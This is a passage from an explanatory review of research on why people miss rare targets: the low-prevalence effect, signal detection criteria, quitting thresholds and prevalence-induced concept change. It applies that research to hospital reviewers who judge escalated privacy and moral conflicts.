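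Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It depends on how well the reader ranks the cases, not on how high a rating must be before the reader acts. A radiologist who demanded much stronger evidence at low prevalence would miss more disease while keeping the same AUC. Gur's result is therefore evidence that readers' ability to tell diseased cases from healthy ones did not change, but it leaves open whether their threshold for acting did.

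The team later reexamined the ratings. *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* reports the average ratings at the highest and lowest prevalence of each abnormality.

| Abnormality | Prevalence | Average rating, healthy cases | Average rating, diseased cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstitial disease | 28% | 17.4 | 34.8 |
| Interstitial disease | 3% | 21.1 | 38.8 |
| Nodule | 21% | 15.4 | 52.6 |
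| Nodule | 2% | 20.1 | 57.6 |
| Pneumothorax | 21% | 4.7 | 59.8 |
| Pneumothorax | 2% | 6.0 | 61.7 |

When disease was rare, the readers' ratings rose by similar amounts for healthy and diseased cases. The ratings should have fallen if rarity had made the readers stricter. Evans and colleagues cite this re-analysis as consistent with a shift in criterion, and it is, but the readers became slightly more willing to see disease, which is the opposite of what happened in the Boston clinic.

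Several features of the study may have contributed to this result. Even the most common abnormality appeared in only 28% of cases, so the contrast between common and rare was smaller than in most search experiments. This cannot fully explain the result, because a prevalence of 2% has produced many misses in other studies. The readers also gave graded ratings instead of deciding whether to call a patient back, so they may never have had to settle on a threshold for action. Finally, they knew they were in a laboratory study, and such studies usually include many abnormal cases. Readers who found fewer than they expected might have started to rate doubtful images higher. The researchers suggest that expectations about the mix of cases may have affected the ratings, but the experiment did not test this directly.

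In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues varied readers' expectations without changing the images. They asked 22 experienced radiologists to read the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen of the images contained nodules, and before a reading the researchers told most of the groups to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal findings. The AUC did not differ significantly between these conditions, according to a news report, Health Imaging's *Radiology*. As with Gur's result, the AUC would not reveal a change of criterion. The lowest expectation, 9 in 30 images, was also far above the prevalence in any screening programme.

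### Hazards on the road

The studies of tools, bags and mammograms used still images that people searched at their own pace. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) tested for the same effect in moving scenes. People watched third-of-a-second dashboard camera clips and were asked whether each showed a hazard that would require a driver to respond, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. In the first experiment, 16 people completed two sessions on different days. Hazards appeared in half of the clips in one session and 4% in the other.

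Participants missed 18.2% of hazards when hazards were common and 39.7% when they were rare. Their false-alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, and c rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while d′ did not change significantly. Extra practice with common hazards does not seem to explain the difference in misses. Participants saw 220 hazards in the high-prevalence session and only 20 in the other, but they missed just 18.9% in the first 40 high-prevalence clips, which contained about 20 hazards.

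In another experiment, 32 new participants missed 36.6% of the hazards at a prevalence of 10% and 56.9% at 1%. Each participant saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so the individual miss rates are very unreliable, but the average is based on 160 hazards. In the experiments where participants learned after every clip whether they had been right, 54 of 64 missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rarer.

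People seem to miss rare targets more often even when the targets are dangerous. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, people were more likely to report a hazard if it looked more dangerous, but at every level of danger they were less likely to report one when hazards were rare. A hospital should therefore not assume that its reviewers will notice a case because it is life-threatening. However, these participants only glimpsed each scene, while a reviewer has time to reread a message.

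### The pooled results

The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues provides the best estimate of the average effect. It makes 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1–30%) and medium prevalence (40–60%). Its 29 publications include Buser's test and the study of cervical smears, but not the 2005 search for tools, the phone game, the Boston mammography study, the study of new airport screeners or the road-hazard experiments. It is therefore largely independent of the findings of the studies it leaves out.

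The researchers converted each result into a standard measure, Hedges' g, so they could combine tasks as different as searching for letters and reading medical images. For the criterion, g is the average c at medium prevalence minus the average c at low prevalence, divided by the standard deviation of c among the people tested, with a small correction for small samples. The pooled value was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. The negative value means c was higher at low prevalence, so people were stricter. If people's criteria follow a bell curve, the typical person at low prevalence was stricter than about 96% of people at medium prevalence.

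A g of 1.8 does not mean that c rose by 1.8, because g is measured in units of the spread between people and c in units of the spread of the evidence. In the first road-hazard experiment, c rose by 0.75, which was enough to double the miss rate. Converting g into a miss rate requires knowing how much people differed from one another and how hard the task was.

For sensitivity, g was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which includes zero. Individual studies can still find a change, and the researchers estimate that 95% of future studies would obtain a g between −0.66 and 0.92. For the criterion, that range is −3.50 to −0.10, so they expect nearly every future study to find some shift towards strictness, though it could be very small or very large.

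Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, whom they defined as radiologists and transport security officers. Together with the mammography and airport studies, this result makes it unlikely that expertise removes the effect, though it does not prove that the two groups are equally affected. They also found no reliable influence of time limits, but the shift was larger in experiments that gave feedback on each trial.

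Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and this tendency was statistically significant for the criterion (p = 0.013) but not for sensitivity. It could arise if researchers or journals left weak results unpublished, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between tasks are a more likely cause, and they note that a few missing null results would not reverse such a large effect. That is a good reason to believe the shift exists, but a weaker reason to trust its estimated size. They also excluded more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the necessary data were not available.

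The meta-analysis provides little evidence about very rare targets, because most of its low-prevalence conditions were between 2 and 5%. The widest gap between two conditions was 48 percentage points, as between 50% and 2%. Within this range, the shift in g grew by about 0.05 for each extra percentage point in the gap. If that linear trend continued, a fall in prevalence from 1% to 0.1% would hardly matter, because it adds less than one point to the gap. On Mitroff and Biggs's logarithmic curve, the same fall would reduce hits by as much as a fall from 10% to 1%. The controlled experiments fit the curve better, since misses rose by 14 percentage points between 10% and 1% in the search for tools and by 20 points in the road-hazard clips. But none of these experiments tested the same targets at both 1% and 0.1%, and many specific kinds of genuine conflict would probably fall in that range.

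## Why are rare targets missed?

When nearly every answer is "no", people make the fewest errors by saying "yes" only on strong evidence, but this makes them miss many of the rare targets. That explains part of the low-prevalence effect. People also stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything, and on quick, easy tasks they sometimes press the wrong key.

### The best criterion

Signal detection theory provides a formula for the best criterion. Suppose a case gives the reviewer evidence of strength x, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, and let p be the prevalence of genuine conflicts. The odds that this case is genuine are then

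[p / (1 − p)] × L(x)

where L(x), the likelihood ratio, is the height of the genuine-conflict curve at x divided by the height of the false-conflict curve. The reviewer should answer "genuine" when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives:

answer "genuine" if L(x) > β, where β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The curves have equal widths, and their centres lie d′/2 above and below the midpoint, so L(x) works out as e raised to the power d′x. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the rule into x > ln β / d′, and the best criterion is therefore:

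c = ln β / d′

When half the cases are genuine and both errors cost the same, β is 1 and c is 0. At a prevalence of 2%, β is 0.98/0.02, or 49, so a reviewer with d′ = 2 should set c at about 1.95. The hit rate is then Φ(1 − 1.95), or 17%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−1 − 1.95), or 0.2%. This reviewer misses five in six genuine conflicts but gets 98.2% of all cases right, compared with 84% at c = 0.

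The result changes if a miss costs more than a false alarm. The next table keeps d′ at 2 and prevalence at 2%.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.79 | 58% | 4% |
| 49 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.49 | −0.36 | 91% | 26% |

At 2% prevalence, a miss has to be 49 times as bad as a false alarm before the best criterion returns to 0. In the hospital's queue, at 1% prevalence, it has to be 99 times as bad. The low-prevalence effect is therefore partly a sensible response to the wrong payoffs. A volunteer in a laboratory has little reason to treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. Airports and hospitals do have a reason, but their staff may not feel the difference. A reviewer who reports a false conflict takes up a supervisor's time and may hear about it the same day, while a missed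 conflict usually goes unnoticed.

The formula also divides by d′, so rarity raises the miss rate more on hard tasks, where d′ is low. Suppose 2% of cases are genuine conflicts, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. If reviewers set their thresholds to maximize overall accuracy, one with d′ = 3 catches 58% of the conflicts, and one with d′ = 1 catches fewer than one in 1,000.

These figures depend on the two curves being equally wide, which may be wrong for baggage images. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reports that recent studies of prevalence favour d<sub>a</sub> with a slope of 0.6 over d′. That slope means the evidence varies about 1.7 times as much among bags with a threat as among harmless ones. With d<sub>a</sub> = 2, the most accurate screener at 2% prevalence would catch about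 45% of threats instead of 17%.

People shift their criterion in the direction the formula predicts, but not as far. In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011), 15 volunteers looked for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of bags. Their d′ was 3.6 both when 6% of bags held a weapon and when 94% did, but c fell from 0.6 to −0.3. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the formula gives 0.76 and −0.76. In the first road-hazard experiment, c rose to 0.99 at 4% prevalence, where the formula gives about 1.3. These comparisons are rough because they use group averages, but they suggest that people on such tasks miss fewer rare targets than someone who cared only about accuracy would.

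### Two thresholds

The formula treats each image as one decision, but a search involves many. A baggage screener judges one object after another and also has to decide when to stop looking. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (2010), Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that rarity affects both kinds of decision. In their account, searchers want more evidence before they call an object a target. They also lower their quitting threshold, so they answer "nothing here" after a shorter or less thorough search.

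In one of Wolfe and Van Wert's experiments, the share of simulated bags with a weapon fell gradually from 100% to zero over 500 bags, then rose again over the next 500. The volunteers' criterion and the time they took to answer "no" changed with the prevalence, but d′ and the time they took to find a weapon did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that a single overall criterion could not explain the results.

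People can spend much less time searching when targets are rare. In the experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, volunteers took 2.7 seconds on average to decide that a bag was harmless when 94% of bags held a weapon, 1.5 seconds when half did, and 1.2 seconds when 6% did. Misses rose from 2% to 6% and then to 15% as weapons became rarer.

People seem to learn when to quit a search partly from how long their successful searches take. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes experiments in which researchers tracked volunteers' eyes and secretly added a target to the display at a chosen moment. When targets appeared early, so that volunteers usually found them fast, the volunteers inspected fewer items before giving up on displays with no target. In one experiment they gave up more than three seconds (25%) sooner than a control group. A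 searcher who has found only a few targets, all of them easy, may therefore stop too soon to find a difficult one.

Each threshold leads to a different kind of miss. A searcher who quits early never looks at the target, while a searcher with a strict criterion looks at it and rejects it. Eye tracking can distinguish the two. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by two of its authors in which 10% of displays held a target. In 76% of misses the searcher had never looked at the target, and in the other 24% they had looked at it but failed to report it. When targets were rare, searchers also spent less time on each non-target and more time on each target, as if they began every inspection inclined to answer "no".

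The proportions differ for radiologists. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24 to 36% of missed targets in mammography lay in areas the radiologist had not searched. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, using the same older studies, puts the share at more than a third. By either estimate, radiologists had looked at or near most of the cancers they missed. These estimates cover misses in general, so they do not show which kind of miss increases when cancer is rare.

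### Hasty key presses

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff offered a simpler explanation. People who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row get into a rhythm, and when a target finally appears, they see it too late to stop themselves from pressing "no" again.

To test this, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among 3 to 18 separate pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half the volunteers could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer. The table gives the share of tools each group missed.

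| Prevalence | No correction key | With the key, first answers | With the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

After corrections, misses no longer rose significantly as tools became rarer, and 94% of the corrections fixed a miss. The response times of the group without the key fit the same explanation. At 2% prevalence, these volunteers answered 231 milliseconds faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit. They also slowed by 161 milliseconds after a miss, although nobody had told them they had made one.

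The experiment shows that many of these misses were slips of the hand, but does not rule out a smaller effect of another kind. Even after corrections, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10%, and ten people are too few to show that such a rise is due to chance.

Van Wert, Wolfe and Horowitz replied in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009). They also let volunteers correct their answers, but used more realistic baggage images, in which objects overlap and weapons are harder to see. The volunteers still missed a larger share of weapons when weapons were rare.

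A later result also counts against haste as a general explanation. If a long run of "no" answers makes people press "no" too quickly, a long run of "yes" answers should make them press "yes" too quickly. When Wolfe and Van Wert put a weapon in 98% of simulated bags, false alarms rose, as expected from a more lenient criterion, but the volunteers did not answer "yes" any faster.

Both sides were probably right about their own tasks. In a sparse display of separate pictures, a searcher can recognise a hammer just after pressing the key. In a cluttered bag, the searcher may never have looked at the knife, or may have taken it for something else, so a second chance to answer does not help. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty responses explain misses in radiology, because a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while their volunteers took less than three seconds a display.

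### Knowing the odds and experiencing them

If searchers become stricter and quit sooner because they expect few targets, a warning that a target is likely should reverse both changes. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 15 new volunteers. In one block of trials, 20% of bags held a weapon, and a symbol shown before each bag indicated either a 6% or a 50% chance that it held one. The volunteers learned roughly what the symbols meant, estimating the chances at 13% and 46%.

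The volunteers searched longer before answering "no" when the symbol meant a 50% chance of a weapon, but they did not miss a reliably smaller share of weapons. The same was true in a block where 80% of bags held a weapon. An earlier study by Lau and Huang also found that misses followed the overall prevalence, even when the cues were always accurate. Each volunteer in the second experiment saw only about 12 weapons after the 6% symbol, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

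Past experience apparently matters more than information about the next case, and its effect builds up slowly. When Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence gradually, their volunteers' behaviour lagged behind the change, which suggested that people judge prevalence over about four dozen trials. Ishibashi and colleagues found that the last 10 trials had little or no effect. They suspect that each trial has a small influence that fades.

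At 1% prevalence, four dozen cases would contain no genuine conflict about 60% of the time, so more often than not the hospital's reviewer would have no recent evidence that genuine conflicts occur at all. A "high risk" label on a message might make the reviewer read for longer, but the cueing results give little reason to expect that it would prevent many misses.

Other experiments show that simply telling people what to expect can change how they search, at least before they have much experience. In *Great expectations*, two groups received instructions that differed in one sentence. One version implied that a display could hold no target, one or two, and the other implied one or two. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that differences of this kind can shorten searches and lower both hits and false alarms. It also cites experiments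 in which people who were told that targets would be rare still missed more of them after long practice. The volunteers in *Great expectations* received no feedback, whereas those in the cueing experiment probably did, because Ishibashi and colleagues used almost the same procedure as in their first experiment, where volunteers learned the answer after every bag. People may rely on what they have been told until they have better evidence.

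Expectations can also influence the answer itself. In Wolfe and Van Wert's account, a searcher who finds nothing always answers "no". Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, dispute this because false alarms are very common when nearly every display holds a target. Some of those false alarms are probably guesses. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* explains that a searcher who is unsure about a display, but knows that most displays hold a target, answers "yes". When targets are rare, the same reasoning favours "no".

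### Displays that never end

A quitting threshold can only matter in tasks where the searcher decides when to stop looking. A sonar operator watches a display that keeps changing and never has to declare that it holds no target. If most misses come from stopping too soon, rarity should increase misses much less in such a task.

Becker and colleagues compared the two situations directly in an online study of 193 people. Everyone looked for a T or an L among similar shapes. Some saw 24 shapes in fixed positions for six seconds, then a new set. The others saw 24 shapes constantly drifting across the screen, each taking about six seconds to cross, and pressed a key only when they saw a target. Targets appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods.

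Volunteers found 43.5% of the rare targets and 48.4% of the more common ones. The reported averages imply a gap of about 6 percentage points for moving shapes and 4 points for still ones. With effects this small, the experiment could not have detected a moderate difference between those gaps, so it does not show that they were equal.

In a second experiment, volunteers had no reason to quit early on the still displays either. One target letter appeared in 40% of all periods and the other in 10%, so half of the periods held a target. Volunteers found the common letter 41.4% of the times it appeared and the rare one 36.8% of the times. The gap was similar for still and moving shapes.

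Becker and his co-authors explain these results with an older model of search, in which people first form a rough impression of the whole display. In that impression, items have higher activation if they are conspicuous or resemble the target, and people look closely only at items above a threshold. If rarity raises this threshold, people inspect fewer items closely. They then stop searching a still image sooner because they run out of items worth inspecting, while with a moving image they keep searching but let more items pass.

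This would explain why so many missed targets are ones that nobody looked at, but it needs a direct test because the researchers did not track eye movements. The volunteers found most of the moving targets near the upper centre of the screen, so they may have watched one region and waited for shapes to enter it. Some may also have looked away for a while, in effect quitting for part of the task.

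### Older searchers

Differences between people provide separate evidence that stopping a search early causes misses. In *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, Goodhew and Edwards (2024) asked 380 people aged 20 to 80 to look for guns among everyday objects. The same 16 pictures with a gun appeared in two blocks, one where 4% of pictures contained a gun and one where 50% did. On average, people missed 13.9% of these guns in the 4% block and 5.4% in the 50% block.

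The gap was slightly smaller for older people (a correlation of −0.13 between age and the size of the gap). Two opposing tendencies contributed to this. Older people searched longer before answering "no", which was associated with a smaller gap. But they also took longer to find guns when guns were common, a sign of slower processing, which was associated with a larger gap. An earlier study of younger adults had found that people who took longer to answer "no" tended to detect a larger share of rare targets (a correlation of 0.66).

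These are correlations, so something else, such as motivation, could lead a person both to search longer and to miss fewer targets. Goodhew and Edwards suspect this because forcing people to answer more slowly has not reliably reduced misses, and a person can stop searching and just wait to press the key. Goodhew and Edwards also advise employers against favouring older applicants for screening work, since their advantage is small and they search more slowly.

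### Reading a case instead of searching an image

None of the experiments above tested a task like that of the hospital's reviewer, who reads a message and perhaps a patient's record. Still, some of the causes depend less on images than others.

The shift towards a stricter criterion should also apply to reading, because the formula for the best criterion contains only prevalence, how bad each kind of error is, and d′. The shift can also happen without a search. In an experiment described by Caruso and colleagues, people judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face. They missed more mismatched pairs when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback on their answers. A reviewer could read every word of the paramedic's message, feel some doubt, and still dismiss it because nearly every similar message has turned out to be a false conflict.

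Reviewers are probably more likely to stop early when there is more to read. A reviewer can take in a four-line message at once, so there is little to skip. But if the decisive fact is on the third page of a patient's record, a reviewer who has opened 200 such records and found nothing may not open this one. Review also differs from visual search in what justifies a "no". A screener says no because they found nothing, while a reviewer can often cite a specific fact, such as a signed consent form. That could protect against careless dismissals, or it could encourage the reviewer to stop too soon, at the first fact that seems to settle the matter.

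Something like the activation threshold might also affect reviewers who skim, because they may read closely only the passages that resemble earlier genuine conflicts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that in visual search, seeded cases drew searchers' eyes towards items that shared features with the seeded targets. It is unknown whether readers do the same with phrases.

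Hasty key presses seem the least likely cause when a case takes a minute to read. They could still happen if one click dismisses a case and opens the next, especially late in a long queue of near-identical messages. An undo button would let the reviewer correct such a slip, but it would not help if they never opened a page, or if they read a message and judged it false. The hospital could partly tell these causes apart by recording which documents a reviewer opened before dismissing a case, though a reviewer may open a document without reading it.

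## When does rarity make people flag too much instead of too little?

Rarity can also make people flag too much, mainly when they sort borderline cases into a loosely defined category and get no feedback on their answers. As clear members of the category become rare, people widen it to include borderline cases. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer affected this way would report trivial conflicts as genuine instead of dismissing genuine ones.

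### Dots, faces and research proposals

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, for half a second each. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and the students had to say whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range. After 200 dots, this share fell in steps to 6% for some students and stayed at 50% for the others. The students got no feedback on their answers.

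When blue dots became rare, the students began to call some shades near the middle of the range blue that they had earlier classed as not blue. Students who saw 50% blue dots throughout judged those shades the same way at the start and the end.

In further experiments, the change still occurred when researchers told students beforehand that blue dots would become less common, when they asked students to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and when they offered a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students. The effect was weakest with the bonus and strongest when researchers only asked students to be consistent, so the request alone seems to have been useless. A sudden drop in prevalence had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, students narrowed the category.

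The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. After threatening faces fell from half of the total to 6%, the students classed some faces they had earlier considered harmless as threats.

The last experiment is the most relevant to the hospital's reviewer, because it required moral judgments of short texts. Eighty-four students acted as members of an ethics board, which decides whether scientists may run a study on people. Each student approved or rejected 240 proposals, which averaged about 25 words and stayed on the screen until the student answered.

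The researchers had first asked 361 people online whether each proposal should go ahead, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely"). They classed proposals with an average above 6 as ethical, those above 4 and up to 6 as ambiguous, and the rest as unethical. They kept only the proposals that raters agreed on most. In one ethical proposal, participants would list the cities they most wanted to visit. In an ambiguous one, they would receive a plant that causes itching but was described as a remedy for it. In an unethical one, they would lick a piece of frozen human faeces.

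For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, the share began to fall after 96 proposals and was about 4% for the last 72. By the end, this group rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start, while the first group's decisions on them did not change.

Missing a gun is an error, but Levari and colleagues point out that questions such as whether to reject an ambiguous proposal have no objectively correct answer, so they could not calculate d′ or c. Their experiment does show that people applied a different standard later in the session. In a hospital, reviewers could therefore treat two messages with the same facts differently depending on when they arrive.

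The experiment's result also may not apply to the hospital's queue. Unethical proposals were common at first, so the students had time to form a standard before the mix changed. A reviewer who has only worked at 1% prevalence may have no earlier standard to depart from.

### Two opposite pressures

Lyu, Levari and colleagues suspected that feedback explained why these results contradict the low-prevalence effect, so they repeated the dot experiment online (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, 2021). Each volunteer judged 600 dots with trial-level feedback (being told after each answer whether it was right) and 600 without it. In both parts, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots.

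Once blue dots became rare, the 51 volunteers in the analysis called fewer dots blue than before when they got feedback, and more when they didn't. The researchers could calculate d′ and c here because they had set their own boundary between blue and not blue and based the feedback on it. The criterion, c, rose with feedback and fell without it, while d′ hardly changed.

The proposed explanation is that people monitor how often they say "yes" and, if they get feedback, which errors they make. The next table shows how both change for a person with d′ = 2 and c = 0 who judges 100 cases.

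| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 50 | 23 |
| Misses | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 8 | 14 |

This person makes 16 errors in each column, but at 10% prevalence about nine in ten of those errors are false alarms. Someone who receives feedback will notice this and can reduce the false alarms by saying "yes" less often. They also hear repeatedly that "no" was right, which teaches them that targets are rare.

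Without feedback, the person can notice only that their "yes" answers have fallen by more than half. Either targets have become rarer or their own standard has become too strict. If they suspect their standard, they will start to accept weaker evidence. Lyu's team thinks people probably make such adjustments unconsciously.

Levari and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people judge things by comparison with what they have recently seen, so a mildly unpleasant proposal seems worse after a run of harmless ones. This could affect even someone who pays no attention to how often they say "yes". The two explanations are compatible, and both fit the results obtained without feedback.

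Feedback can also continue to affect people's judgments after it stops. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment with dots, volunteers who did the part with feedback first remained stricter in the part without it. In a second experiment, 48 volunteers sorted bumpy and rounded shapes. Those who started without feedback widened the category as its members became rare, but those who had just finished the feedback part did not. A hospital that trains reviewers on a realistic mix of cases and corrects them after each one might therefore make them strict before they start work.

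### Blood cells, faces and road hazards

Medical images usually have a right answer, even if it is hard to see, whereas the boundary between blue and purple is largely a matter of opinion. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify blast cells, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia, in images of white blood cells. The experiment had two parts, one with feedback and one without. In each part, half of the first 120 images showed a blast cell, but only 20% of the next 240 did. Nobody told participants these proportions.

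With feedback, both groups became stricter when blast cells were rare, though the professionals' criterion shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably. The table gives the average criterion (c) in the part without feedback.

| | c at 50% prevalence | c at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, no earlier feedback | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Novices, after the feedback part | 0.89 | 0.91 |
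| Professionals, no earlier feedback | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Professionals, after the feedback part | 0.55 | 0.51 |

In three of the four rows, people became slightly more lenient, as prevalence-induced concept change would predict. None of these changes is statistically significant, but each row covers only 9 to 13 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

People judging without feedback sometimes started with a strict standard rather than a neutral one. The novices who had just finished the feedback part stayed strict through 120 images, although half of the images showed blast cells. Professionals with no earlier feedback also began with a strict criterion (0.37), perhaps because they rarely see blast cells at work, though the researchers do not know how common the cells are there.

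Knowing that targets are rare can also make people stricter, even without feedback. In an earlier study of the same task, which Lyu and colleagues describe, the researchers told participants the prevalence before each block of images but not whether each answer was right. Participants still became stricter when blast cells were rare. Knowing that few of their patients had cancer probably affected the radiologists in the Boston mammography study too.

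The students in Levari's study widened their idea of blue even though they knew that blue dots would become less common. But they didn't know how much less common, and the category had no clear boundary. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the clarity of the boundary matters, though no study has tested this systematically. In experiments where people got no feedback and didn't know the prevalence, they consistently widened vague categories such as "blue", but only sometimes widened categories with a clearer standard.

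Face matching falls in between, because two photographs either show the same person or do not, but the viewer may find it hard to tell. In the experiments in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching* (Papesh, Heisick and Warner, 2018), the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. Without it, misses fell slightly and false alarms rose, according to Lyu and colleagues. Two other teams tested face matching without feedback. One found a more lenient criterion when mismatches were rare, and the other found no significant change. Fingerprint examiners also became stricter with feedback but showed no shift without it.

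When people judged road clips, rarity made them stricter about what they called a hazard, even without feedback. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* combined answers from the earlier dashboard-camera experiments with ratings from 48 other drivers, who scored each clip's danger from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated how dangerous a clip had to look before people were equally likely to answer "hazard" and "no hazard". With feedback, this threshold was 0.30 higher when hazards were rare than when they were common. Without feedback, it was 0.13 higher, which was still statistically significant.

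This study found a significant low-prevalence effect overall even when people received no feedback. When the hazards were split into quarters by how dangerous they were, the effect without feedback was not significant in any single quarter. Caruso and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they describe the study as finding the effect only with feedback. The experiments with and without feedback had only 16 participants each.

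### Visual search with and without feedback

The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues provides the broadest comparison for visual search. Across 56 comparisons from 28 publications, the shift towards a stricter criterion was larger in experiments with trial-level feedback than in those without it. The average g for the criterion was 0.97 more negative (stricter) with feedback (regression coefficient b = −0.97, 95% confidence interval −1.86 to −0.08, p = .034).

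The average across all experiments was −1.80. If the two groups differ by 0.97, experiments without feedback must average roughly −0.8 or lower, so people searching without feedback still became stricter, on average, when targets were rare.

The confidence interval for b nearly reaches zero, and the researchers ran 24 such regressions, so about one would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. They also compared different experiments, which may have differed in more than feedback. But feedback was their main question from the start, and the experiments that varied it directly mostly show an effect in the same direction.

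Block feedback, a summary of performance at the end of a block of trials, had no reliable effect (b = 0.14, p = .454). All six estimates with block feedback came from one publication, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of weekly or monthly reports to staff. If feedback after each trial does make people stricter, laboratory experiments that use it may overstate how often people miss rare targets at work.

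Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found signs of prevalence-induced concept change in visual search itself. Participants looked for a T among Ls in blocks where 80% or 20% of displays held a target. With feedback, 106 participants missed more targets at 20% prevalence and gave up sooner on displays without a target. Without feedback, another 98 participants showed no reliable change in either measure, but they made more false alarms at 20%.

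Cox interprets the extra false alarms as a more lenient criterion, but that should also have reduced misses, and misses did not reliably fall. People might instead have become slightly worse at telling the letters apart, or misses may have fallen by too little for the study to detect. The conference abstract gives no error rates or values of d′ and c, so we can't tell which explanation is right. In visual search, removing feedback usually makes the shift towards a stricter criterion smaller, but there is little evidence that it reverses the shift.

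### Two predictions for a reviewer of moral conflicts

The hospital's reviewer rarely learns whether an answer was right, but may still know that most escalated cases are false, either because a manager said so or because the reviewer has found an ordinary explanation for hundreds of cases in a row. If so, the low-prevalence effect predicts that the reviewer will dismiss some genuine conflicts. The errors the reviewer does hear about may also be mostly false alarms, because missed conflicts usually go unnoticed. None of the studies above tested such one-sided feedback, but if people adjust to the errors they hear about, it should make them less willing to flag a case.

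Prevalence-induced concept change predicts that the reviewer will instead start to report trivial conflicts as genuine. The best evidence for this is the research-proposal experiment, whose task is closer to the reviewer's than any visual search, but it is a single experiment with students. The prediction that the reviewer will miss conflicts has far more evidence, including studies of professionals, although nearly all of it comes from images. Missing genuine conflicts therefore seems the likelier danger for a reviewer who knows how rare they are. Over-reporting is more likely if the reviewer does not know this and serious cases have recently become less common.

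The same reviewer could also make both errors, because the job combines questions of fact, such as whether a patient signed a consent form, with questions of degree, such as how serious a danger must be before it conflicts with a privacy rule. The ethics of a research proposal is also a question of degree. For example, a neighbour might ask when a patient will be discharged so that she can feed his cat until then. After several medical emergencies, a reviewer would probably see no conflict in this request. After months without one, the same request might seem to involve a conflict between the patient's privacy and his interests. That reviewer could flag the neighbour's message and still dismiss the paramedic's without opening the patient's record. The students could not overlook information in this way, because each proposal was a few lines long and entirely visible.

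A more lenient reviewer would catch slightly more genuine conflicts but raise many more false alarms. If the reviewer of the 1,000 cases, with d′ = 2, lowers c from 0 to −0.3, average hits rise from 8.4 to 9.0 out of 10 and false alarms rise from 157 to about 240. That is roughly 130 extra false alarms for each extra genuine conflict found, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 130 times as bad as a false alarm.

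## Does inserting cases with known answers reduce misses?

In laboratory searches, people find more of the rare real targets when researchers insert extra ones, but only if the inserted targets resemble the real ones. Airports have long inserted images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. The evidence from airports shows that screeners' scores on these images roughly distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but it does not establish that inserting the images helps screeners find real weapons.

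### How threat image projection works

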